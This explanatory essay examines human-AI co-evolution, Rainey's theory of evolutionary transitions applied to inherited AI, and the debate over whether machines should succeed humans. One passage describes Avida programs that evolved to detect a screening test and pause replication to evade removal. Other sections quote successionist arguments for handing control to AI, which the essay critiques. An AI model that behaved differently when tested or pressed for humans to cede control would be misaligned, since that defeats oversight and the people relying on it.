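Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, offer an explanation for why studies disagree about whether recommendations broaden or narrow taste. They simulated shoppers and music listeners using records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. People who followed more recommendations ended up with more varied choices. Yet when the simulation kept the share of recommendations fixed, everyone's choices became less varied over time. A study that compares people at one moment could therefore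 find that recommendations broaden taste, while a study that follows people over time could find the opposite.

It is less clear that the recommendations caused the narrowing, because following more of them changed the level of variety but had little effect on its decline. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 80 per cent of their options were items that were already popular or that they had chosen before, which could narrow their tastes even without a recommender.

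Chatbots may create a similar loop. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes people and AI systems as closely coupled but distinct agents when they learn from each other. This is co-evolution through learning, which can take place within weeks and does not require heritable differences in how many children people have.

### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, combines the knowledge of many buyers and sellers, although a market is not a person. Farrell and his colleagues reject the assumption that large models are intelligent agents in the making. Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, explains that a cultural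 technology changes how knowledge passes from mind to mind. He regards language models as a new form of information retrieval.

In a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell wrote that this view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". In the May 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, he and Shalizi describe AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly accept the view but often treat culture narrowly, as something to measure rather than something people argue over.

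The view explains much about how language models work, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. It explains less about systems that discover things nobody has written. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses a famous move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo calculated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. It had learned the move by playing against itself rather than by imitating human players. AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems are further examples.

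Farrell and his co-authors could answer that markets also produce results no participant planned. But the systems METR tested can carry out a long programming task, which a market does not do. A model can be a cultural technology when a student asks it about Roman history and an agent when a company gives it a project to finish. The comparison with print is therefore a good reason to study AI's effects on society, but it does not rule out machines that act on their own.

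### Whether the record extends to AI

Critics of the co-evolution view point out that past tools never designed their successors. People designed each new axe and bred each new kind of cow. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* warns that intelligent robots could build more of themselves and improve their own designs. That would have no precedent in three million years of toolmaking.

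Defenders can reply that tools have long helped people make better tools. Machinists use lathes to make parts for more precise lathes, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on old ones. Self-improving AI would take this further, but as of 2026 AI still depends on people to choose research questions, build chip factories and supply electricity. That may change, because companies are trying to automate all of these jobs.

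The two sides also use "continuous" in different senses. The word can mean that people and machines will keep influencing each other, or that change will stay gradual. Veitas and Weinbaum claim only the first, since what they call "intelligence expansion" includes sudden explosions as well as slow growth. Their account is therefore compatible with a singularity. Change that stayed gradual would rule one out, but the historical record gives little reason to expect that. By Waring and Wood's own reasoning, human adaptation became far faster when people began to rely on culture as well as genes, so it could speed up again.

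Influence between humans and tools can become one-sided. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Today a person adds little to the best chess programs. In Go, the first version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Professional players still change how they play after studying the programs' moves, though the programs no longer need human games to learn.

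A laboratory could test whether AI research follows the same pattern by comparing people working without AI, AI working without people, and the two working together. Epoch AI's experiment covered part of this comparison, and models working alone fell well short of a method that people had invented. If mixed teams keep a clear lead as models improve, the history of humans and tools will remain a useful guide. If AI alone matches the mixed teams across several generations of models, and each generation designs the next, the critics will have been right that AI differs in kind from earlier tools.

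## Whether humans and AI could become one evolving unit

For natural selection to act on people and AI as a unit, they would have to reproduce together, so that children inherited both. A research team of people and AI does not do this, though it may do better research than either could alone. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks joint reproduction could happen. His proposal relies on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which describes how separate living things became parts of larger ones. It would take many generations but needs no implants, unlike Kurzweil's merger, in which people add artificial parts to their brains within a lifetime.

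### The eight transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in 1995, in a book and an article. In the article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmary and Maynard Smith, 1995), they wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. Some lineages did, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry suggested that a few rare changes in how living things store and pass on information were responsible. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight original transitions. The last column of the table applies West and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires a new kind of individual.

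| Before | After | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Loose molecules that copy themselves | Such molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and proteins | No |
| Simple cells (prokaryotes) | Complex cells (eukaryotes) | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled organisms | Many-celled organisms | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies, such as beehives | Yes, in some species |
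| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

In the cases marked "yes", things that once reproduced independently can now reproduce only as part of a larger whole, and they usually divide the work among themselves. A liver cell, for example, descends from free-living cells but cannot leave the body and start its own population.

The last row has drawn the most criticism. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that human societies did not arise by free-living things joining into a larger individual, so the list mixes different kinds of event. In his 2015 revision, Szathmáry kept human language but reduced the list to seven transitions. He combined the first two, treated sex as part of the origin of complex cells, and added the origin of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight.

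West and colleagues set two conditions for a group to become a new individual. Its members must be unable to reproduce without one another, and there must be so little conflict between them that the group behaves like a single organism. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither. People and their gut bacteria also meet neither, although they have lived together for millions of years, so a long, close association is not enough to create a new individual.

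None of these transitions ended evolution. Each added a level at which selection can act, while selection continued at the older levels. Single-celled algae still live beside many-celled plants. Mitochondria, the parts of a complex cell that supply most of its energy, still carry some of their own DNA, which mutates. Cells inside a body can also evolve in ways that harm it, as they do in cancer. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have outlived the animals in which they began.

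### Mergers of relatives and mergers of strangers

Biologists distinguish "fraternal" transitions, in which relatives join, from "egalitarian" ones, in which unrelated partners join. The many-celled body arose through a fraternal transition. Every cell in an animal descends from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell carries nearly identical genes to the cells that produce eggs or sperm. Genes that make the skin cell serve the body can therefore spread even though the skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation.

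According to Szathmáry, multicellular life arose more than twenty times but became large and complex only in plants, animals and fungi. West and colleagues find that it became permanent only where cells stayed together after dividing. Where unrelated cells can form a group, as in slime molds, some can exploit the others' work.

The complex cell is an egalitarian union that arose when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a simple cell from a different branch of life. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria. The partners were not kin, so something else had to align their interests. West and colleagues think the main factor is how a partner reaches its next host. Bacteria that can pass only from a mother to her offspring do best when she has many offspring. Bacteria that can also move between unrelated hosts can do well even while harming the host they are leaving. Hosts sometimes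 control such partners by punishing them, as some squid do when they expel bacteria that fail to glow.

Humans and AI would be unrelated in this sense, so how a child gets its AI matters more than how intelligent the AI is or how much people like it.

### How selection can begin to act on a group

Selection between groups can't make groups better at reproducing until they already reproduce, vary and pass on their traits. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. He proposes that the surroundings can supply the missing conditions at first, as scaffolding supports an unfinished building.

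Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the example of bacteria in a pond with scattered reeds. The bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat. Each mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The spacing of the reeds keeps the mats separate, and each new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Mats that last longer or send out more colonists become more common, although no cell has evolved the ability to form a reproducing group.

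In an experiment that Rainey reports in the same article, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell applied this idea to a partnership between two separate strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and an equal mixture looks yellow.

1. They put an equal mixture into each of 60 small wells.
2. After 48 hours, they chose the 30 communities closest to yellow and discarded the rest.
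3. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample in a fresh well, which made 60 communities again.
4. They did this for 35 rounds, or 70 days. In a control experiment, they chose the 30 communities at random.

In the control experiment, the green cells took over because they grow slightly faster. With selection for yellow, the communities stayed mixed because selection between communities overcame selection between cells.

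The outcome makes sense because the sampling was imprecise. Suppose green cells gain enough in each round to turn an equal mixture 55 per cent green. After 35 rounds without selection for colour, there would be about 1,100 green cells for every red one. But nearly one in five samples of 100 cells from an equal mixture would contain 45 or fewer green cells, and a sample that started with 45 would end the round at 50 per cent green. By keeping the yellowest communities, the researchers kept those in which chance had cancelled out the green cells' advantage.

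The experiment shows that selection can act on a partnership whose members have no tendency to cooperate, but not that such partners come to need each other. Rainey predicts that they would, and cites mathematical models in which the strains can evolve to influence each other's growth. In those models, new communities continued to resemble their parents even after the modellers removed the scaffold. In the laboratory, the researchers decided what counted as success and moved every sample by hand, so the experiment was a form of breeding. In a human society, laws or customs would have to determine which partnerships succeeded and how they spread.

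### Persistent, reproducing and inherited AI

Biologists have proposed several evolutionary transitions involving people. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes one in which a tribe and its culture formed a new kind of individual, a "sociont", more than half a million years ago. Rainey doubts that societies could become individuals. One society can replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies don't produce daughter societies that resemble them, as beehives do. He thinks a partnership between humans and AI is far more likely to become an individual, and has called it "imminently realizable".

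In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, developed the idea in an opinion article in *PNAS*. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces its opening, which describes a hypothetical AI spread through the world's institutions that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Such a system would learn from people and influence them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI could become the information centre of a combined system while humans supplied energy and reproduction. The institute sees early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people marry, what jobs they get and what education they receive.

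These signs show influence and dependence, but not joint reproduction. People also depend on electricity, which affects how they live and whom they meet, but they don't inherit a particular power station from their parents.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey drew this distinction more sharply. He asks how a species could produce a new component from within itself and then combine with it, and he compares three possibilities.

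| Kind of AI | Does the AI reproduce? | Do human-AI pairs have offspring pairs? | Could a new individual result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI, which developers keep updating | No | No | Not by itself |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and evolve | Yes | Only if they stay tied to human families | Yes |
| AI that parents pass on to children | Through the family | Yes | Yes, the clearest case |

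Persistent AI can change human evolution by affecting who has children, much as dairy farming did. But there are only one or a few such systems, and they have no offspring, so human-AI pairs can't compete to leave more descendants. Rainey mentions a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only while they use a particular AI. Selection would then favour people who could live with that AI, but only the people would reproduce. The AI that Rainey and Hochberg described in 2025 is persistent, so by the 2026 test it could prepare the way for a new individual but not create one.

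Like the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, AI that copied itself would start with interests of its own, and people would need ways to police it. Rainey gives a discouraging example from Avida, a digital world in which programs far simpler than today's AI compete for processor time. Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. Programs soon evolved to detect the test and pause their copying until they were back in the main population. When he varied the test at random, other programs evolved to get round that too.

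In his 2026 article, Rainey also applies his theory to businesses. Firms vary and compete but rarely have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in its AI, someone could copy that AI to another city, where it would recruit staff and run a similar company. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also focuses on organisations, because he finds it unclear how people and self-copying AI would otherwise enter such a transition.

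Businesses could reproduce much faster than families, so this version might matter sooner. Restaurant chains already open similar branches by following a manual, and AI might make the copies more exact. But employees can leave, and they have children whether or not the firm opens another branch, so they would not depend on it for reproduction as a liver cell depends on the body. Selection would act on the organisations without making their staff parts of a new individual.

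### What would happen if children inherited their parents' AI

The clearest case is Rainey's 2023 example, in which a law requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The copy includes whatever the parent's AI has learned from years of use. This would not require altering human genes or implanting computers in people's brains.

Suppose each child receives a copy of the mother's AI. At first, one mother in ten has an AI with a learned habit, such as finding reliable childcare, that leads her to have 2.2 children on average, while other mothers have 2.0. All the children survive and keep the AI they inherit. The share of people with the helpful AI then changes as follows.

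| Generations | Share with the helpful AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 23 | 50% |

This is natural selection acting on pairs of humans and AIs. The AI spreads because its users have more children, who inherit it and pass it on. If the government instead gave every child the same new AI, the mothers would not pass on their advantage.

People and their AI could then adapt to each other. A gene that makes people more willing to take advice helps them if their family's AI gives good advice and harms them if it doesn't. If a mother passes on both the gene and a good AI, her descendants benefit from the combination. After many generations, people might do badly without their AI, just as the AI could not spread without people. The law might then no longer be necessary, because families who abandoned their AI would leave fewer descendants.

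Rainey also asks whether children should inherit AI from one parent or both. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother. If they came from both parents, a mitochondrion that multiplied faster than its rivals could spread even if it made the child weaker. Two inherited AI systems could compete in a similar way. One that persuaded the child to ignore the other would be passed on more often, whether or not its advice was better.

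Like an AI, a hammer can pass from parent to child and affect how well people live. Rainey replies that a hammer hardly changes in response to its owner, whereas an AI learns from its user and reacts at once. This difference is real but one of degree. A family farm changes with each owner's work and affects how many children the next generation can feed, so land may be harder for him to distinguish from AI than a hammer is.

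A human and an AI that reproduced and evolved as a unit would not necessarily be a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a single mind would require further kinds of organisation. For example, an aphid reproduces together with the bacteria it inherits from its mother, but nobody considers them one mind. Forming a single mind also doesn't require reproducing as a unit. Otto and the notebook he uses as his memory may form one extended mind, as Clark and Chalmers argued, even though they have no offspring that inherit both.

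### The warning from mitochondria

A merger can leave one partner in control. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which contains most of the complex cell's genes, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. The nucleus also holds the genes for nearly all of the mitochondrion's proteins. According to University of Miami Medicine's *dissecting our cellular power plants*, the mitochondrion's own DNA encodes only 13 of its roughly 1,400 kinds of protein.

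Rainey fears that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Humans started the partnership by building AI, but Rainey argues that "the provenance of the parts becomes evolutionarily irrelevant" once selection acts on the whole. The partner best able to coordinate information and reproduction may take control, even if the other created it.

Hochberg is calmer about such a change. In the statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he says it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms of life. He is right about the past, but this does not answer the worry. The stability of the whole may not comfort a person who has become part of it, because selection on the whole would protect human freedom or happiness only if these helped the human-AI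 pair to reproduce.

The comparison supports only part of Rainey's warning. It shows that partners can become very unequal, but not that the one that begins a merger tends to lose control. Nobody knows whether the archaeon swallowed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. If the archaeon did the swallowing, the partner that began the merger also ended up in control. Szathmáry found the question less clear in 2015 than it had been twenty years earlier, because biologists disagreed about whether cells could engulf others before they had mitochondria.

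The roles of humans and AI are just as uncertain. In the example of inherited devices, the AI looks more like the mitochondrion because it is passed down through one parent and depends entirely on its host from the start, while the human begins with far more independence.

The biological causes of the mitochondrion's decline may not apply to people either. West and colleagues explain that bacteria living inside a host often form small, asexual populations, in which chance can remove mildly useful genes. The human population is huge and reproduces sexually, so people would lose genes much more slowly. But they could lose skills within a generation, without any genetic change. A family that had always let its AI manage money, medicine and travel might be unable to manage them itself.

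Humans could become subordinate to AI without dying out. Szathmáry points out that in an egalitarian transition neither partner can give up reproducing altogether, because neither can produce the other. A hive can have sterile workers because the queen produces more of them, but an AI that depended on human partners would need those humans to keep having children. As in Butler's letter, this would protect people only as long as the machines needed them.

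### What stands in the way

No AI today has a line of descent tied to human families. A company trains a model and provides it to millions of users at once, so one family's AI differs from another's mainly in its settings, its saved conversations and the company that made it. Parents do hand down phones and accounts, as Rainey says, but the model that answers the child's questions is usually the same one the neighbours use. Companies also replace their models every few months. A child born in 2026 might become a parent around 2053, and her mother's AI would be long out of date by then. Rainey replies that hardware and operating systems can change as long as the learned part passes to the child. That would work only if a new model given the old records behaved much like the old one.

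People can also switch AIs. In the example above, suppose nine in ten children replaced their inherited AI with one chosen at random from those in use among their parents' generation. The helpful AI would then need more than 6,000 years, instead of about 600, to reach half the population. In practice people would not choose at random, so if one AI clearly helped parents, other families would buy it within months, and selection through family size would hardly matter.

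Switching also changes what kind of AI succeeds. An AI companion that led its users to have 10% fewer children would slowly decline if it could pass only from parent to child. If users could recommend it to friends, it could reach most of a country in a year anyway. West and colleagues associate this sideways spread with conflict between partners, and it is how people get their AI now. The biology therefore predicts that AI and its users will often have different interests. That is a reason for sanctions, such as leaving a bad service, rather than a sign that the two are merging.

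Time is a further obstacle, because even with perfect inheritance and a 10 per cent advantage in family size, the helpful AI took 23 generations to reach half the population. The spread of self-copying AI of the kind that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear would depend little on human reproduction, so a partnership that took centuries to form would offer no protection against it.

According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's latest article sets out how to recognise a transition and does not predict that one will happen. That is easier to defend than his 2023 statement that such transitions were "imminently realizable". The rule for copying devices could be introduced quickly, but the evolution that followed would be slow.

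Rainey worries that a government or a religious group could require families to use AI that promotes its aims and to pass it on to their children. Such a rule would harm people long before selection had any effect. The right to delete an inherited system, or to switch to another company's, would protect them and also prevent humans and AI from becoming one evolving unit. Laws that let people take their data with them would make switching easier, but they would also make it easier to copy a parent's AI for a child.

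## Whether machines ought to succeed humans

Some writers think that machines not only will take over from humans but ought to. Critics and journalists call this view successionism. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast that machines would surpass us, but the claim that this would be good needs a separate argument.

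### Replacement, transformation and handover

People who argue about succession often have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What becomes of humans | Who decides the future |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | They die out, and newly built machines take their place | Machines |
| Transformation | They become post-biological, for example as minds running on computers | Beings who were once human |
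| Handover | They live on as biological humans | Machines |

Kurzweil describes humans being transformed by merging with machines, whereas Butler imagined machines succeeding humans, who would live on as their domestic animals. A mixture is also possible, with some people copying their minds into computers and others staying as they are under the rule of machines.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

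Since 2014 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, has compared humans to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup. He hoped then that humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence. By April 2025, according to *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, he thought it "increasingly appears" that they are. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

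*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk had claimed that we are building a successor species. But Musk does not say in the post what happens to humans afterwards, and his bootloader metaphor leaves the question open, since a bootloader stays in the computer and runs again at the next start.

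Musk's later interviews fit a handover better than a replacement. *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), republished by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, is a translation by the WeChat account AGI 2050 of one such interview, broadcast on 20 October. In it he said that humans could not keep control of machines a million times more capable than themselves. He expected the machines to watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. The comparison offers limited comfort, because chimpanzees are endangered, largely through hunting and the loss of their forests.

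On 1 December, Tablet magazine released an interview in which Musk directly answered a question about the bootloader. In AGI 2050's translation, which 虎嗅网 republished, he said that humans should not bow out. He argued that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, so humans should remain as its last safeguard. He prefers the future in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people. He also recalled that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans.

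These answers count against Marcus's reading. But Musk's reason for keeping humans, as a safeguard, could stop applying once the machines prove reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Musk may well prefer that humans survive but not consider it essential.

### The case for welcoming successors

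Moravec compared robots to children, and in his 1999 book *Robot* he accepted that intelligent machines might displace us from existence. Based on this comparison, he thought we should give them every advantage and "bow out" when we could no longer contribute, perhaps after a comfortable retirement. The lack of shared genes does not by itself undermine the comparison, since adoptive parents can see their children as carrying on what they care about. A machine that had learned from human books, science and art might likewise carry on much of what humans care about.

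The comparison between machines succeeding humans and children succeeding their parents also fails because children outlive parents who were going to die anyway, whereas machines might displace people who would otherwise have lived on and had children of their own. Parents can hope their children outlive them without wanting to be displaced by them.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner for his work on how machines learn from reward, has made the best-known case for preparing for succession. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for it instead of resisting it. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

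1. No government or organisation imposes a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion covers both the transformation of humans through AI augmentation and their replacement by separate machines. His argument is weakest where it infers from the lack of a single worldview that humanity cannot stop developing superintelligence. Countries with deep disagreements still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to enforce, but it would not require agreement on how to run the world.

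The fourth step is also uncertain. Humans gained power over other animals largely through intelligence, but the cleverest humans do not usually govern the rest, because power also depends on laws, wealth and force. If machines greatly surpassed us in every practical ability, the comparison with other animals would be the better guide to who would hold power.

Sutton also offers reasons to welcome the change, which he sees as one of the universe's great stages, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so people can have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. The makers of designed minds could understand them and improve them deliberately. He thinks we can choose whether to regard these minds as our offspring and take pride in them. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he recommends "courage,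 pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel accepted all four steps but objected that kinship is not enough. He argued that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would gladly hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Similarly, a Russian who wanted change under the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. Patel suggested giving AI sound values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether any values are universal and added that most people already have little control over the world. He considered it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants.

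That last point also applies to people who build successors, since they impose a future on everyone else. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation". If a few companies replaced humanity without asking the rest of us, the change would be neither voluntary nor decentralized.

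Dan Faggella, the founder of the research firm Emerj, accepts machines succeeding humans only if they meet certain conditions. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He does not assume that whichever machine wins the AI race will be worthy, and he has called for international limits on that race.

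Faggella's standard improves on Sutton's argument because it gives people grounds to reject a bad successor. It is less clear who should apply the standard, or how we could recognise moral value greater than our own. Greater worth also does not by itself give anyone the right to displace others, just as a neighbour who leads a fuller life than mine has no right to take my house.

### Thermodynamics and the will of the universe

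Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases its case for succession on physics. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. He was later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter arranges itself when energy flows through it.

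England's theory builds on a result about heat. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a microscopic change with that of its exact reverse:

*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat released into the surroundings, *T* is their temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Matter that absorbs energy and releases it as heat can therefore get stuck in new arrangements. Some of these may be especially good at absorbing energy, as living things are.

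Jezos infers that physics favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, which find and use more energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him as writing that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". At its strongest, the argument is that intelligence is no accident, and that people who try to stop its growth are resisting the process that produced them.

The equation does not support such a strong claim. It has no term for intelligence, and a wildfire can release a forest's stored energy in days without any. It also compares a change with its reverse without giving the speed of either. For example, thermodynamics favours graphite over diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years.

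Even a proven tendency towards intelligence would not create a duty to promote it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality pass from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining the step. The e/acc argument needs a premise to bridge that gap:

1. The universe tends towards greater intelligence.
2. People ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards.
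3. Therefore people ought to promote greater intelligence.

The second premise is an implausible moral claim. Natural selection also produced the smallpox virus, and doctors did nothing wrong by eradicating it. *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* describes a hypothetical hard-core supporter who would reply that increasing entropy was always the universe's true goal and that humans rebelled by wanting love, friendship and survival. Even if the universe had such a goal, we would still need a reason to share it.

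The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He warned that "fittest" suggests "best", although which organisms are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He added that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He concluded that moral progress depends "not on imitating the cosmic process" but on combating it.

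Huxley drew too sharp a contrast between evolution and ethics, since affection and cooperation also evolved, but his argument against treating survival as proof of merit does not depend on that contrast. If machines outcompeted us, that would show only that they were better at competing, just as it would if lichens displaced other plants in a colder climate.

Hume's point also limits what opponents of succession can claim, since our evolved desire to survive does not prove that we ought to survive. *Alignment and succession* raises a related problem for people who reject grand moral principles and want everyone to pursue their own desires. AI researchers could then pursue their desire to build powerful machines, and the machines could pursue theirs, until humans had lost control. A critic who objects to this also needs a principle, such as a right not to be killed or ruled without consent.

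### The welfare of the successors

Successionists can avoid Hume's objection by beginning with a moral premise. Suppose happiness matters equally whatever a being is made of, and the best world is the one with the most happiness. Suppose also that a digital mind could be as happy as a person while using one watt, whereas a human body uses about 100. The energy that keeps one person alive could then support about 100 happy machines. On these assumptions, replacing humans with machines would make the world better, whether or not evolution leads to it.

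This is the strongest argument for succession because it is based on what would be gained. It also explains why Page's charge of speciesism has force, since "they are not human" is a poor reason to ignore suffering. But people can give machines full moral consideration and still object to being replaced by them, just as residents of a city can respect newcomers without giving up their homes.

The argument also gives little reason to eliminate humans while resources are plentiful. If humans kept 0.01 per cent of the available energy, the machines would still have the other 99.99 per cent. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a compromise of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A strict maximiser would still want the last 0.01 per cent, but strict maximisation would also allow a government to kill its citizens and replace them with happier ones, which most people would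 take as a reason to reject it.

### Successors without consciousness

The welfare argument collapses if the successors feel nothing, as in Bostrom's scenario of the Mindless Outsourcers.

*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes Jezos as seeing "no need to worry" about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because he thinks they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. This would be reassuring if consciousness did useful work that no unconscious process could do as efficiently, but nobody has shown that it does. Consciousness may have helped animals and still be unnecessary for machines, just as feathers help birds fly but aircraft don't need them.

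Theories of consciousness disagree about whether computers could be conscious. Functionalists hold that any machine that organised information in the right way would be. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary computer could simulate a whole brain and have almost no experience. Behavioural tests cannot easily settle the disagreement, because a chatbot trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

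AI researchers are uncertain as well. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 of them for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. Among 838 American adults, the medians were 30 and 60 per cent. These are opinions about a question nobody knows how to settle, and they concern whether any such AI will exist, not whether the most powerful AI will be conscious.

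Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious is a strong reason to wait. If humans handed over the world to unconscious machines and then died out, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A century's delay would take up only a ten-millionth of a future that lasted a billion years. This uncertainty does not rule out succession forever, but consciousness alone would not justify it, since conscious successors might be miserable.

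### Whether transformation also ends humanity

Uncertainty about consciousness affects people who hope to become machines as well as those who hope to be replaced by them. Torres argues that the two groups have more in common than they admit. Many who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to take over, as long as these are transformed versions of ourselves. Torres cites Sam Altman's belief that humans must merge with machines to survive.

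Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from replacing humanity with one. Some people want only the first and expect the two species to coexist. Torres considers this implausible because biological humans would be useless to the posthumans while still taking up resources, and so would soon die out. If so, creating or becoming a posthuman species would have the same result as replacing humanity.

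Defenders can reply that the fate of individual people matters, not the fate of the species. If every human chose to change gradually and kept their memories and relationships, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying, whereas everyone would die in a replacement.

This reply is convincing only if people survive the transformation. Suppose a clinic scans a woman's brain and starts a digital copy while she is still in the waiting room. The copy remembers her childhood, but she would hardly agree to die just because it exists. Moravec's layer-by-layer operation avoids having two of her at once, but that does not prove she survives. If people do not survive copying, then those transformed this way die and are replaced, though perhaps with their consent.

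Consent also requires a real alternative. If people who refused to change could no longer earn a living or own land, their agreement would mean little. Torres is right that those who refused would depend on the goodwill of more powerful beings, but wrong to treat their extinction as obvious, since powerful groups sometimes protect others who are of no use to them. The difference between transformation and replacement therefore depends on whether people can refuse and still live well.

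### Humans kept but no longer in charge

Handing control to AI would let humanity survive, but it would still raise the question of consent. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an AI developer who did not want humanity to lose control permanently but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The essayist Scott Alexander, for instance, suggested that people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

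There is a serious case for letting an AI govern humans. Human governments start wars and neglect future generations, and people already trust doctors and pilots with their lives. If an AI were wiser and kinder than any government, refusing its rule might lead to millions of deaths. Teslo answers that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under AI rule, or when most of humanity would have agreed to that rule.

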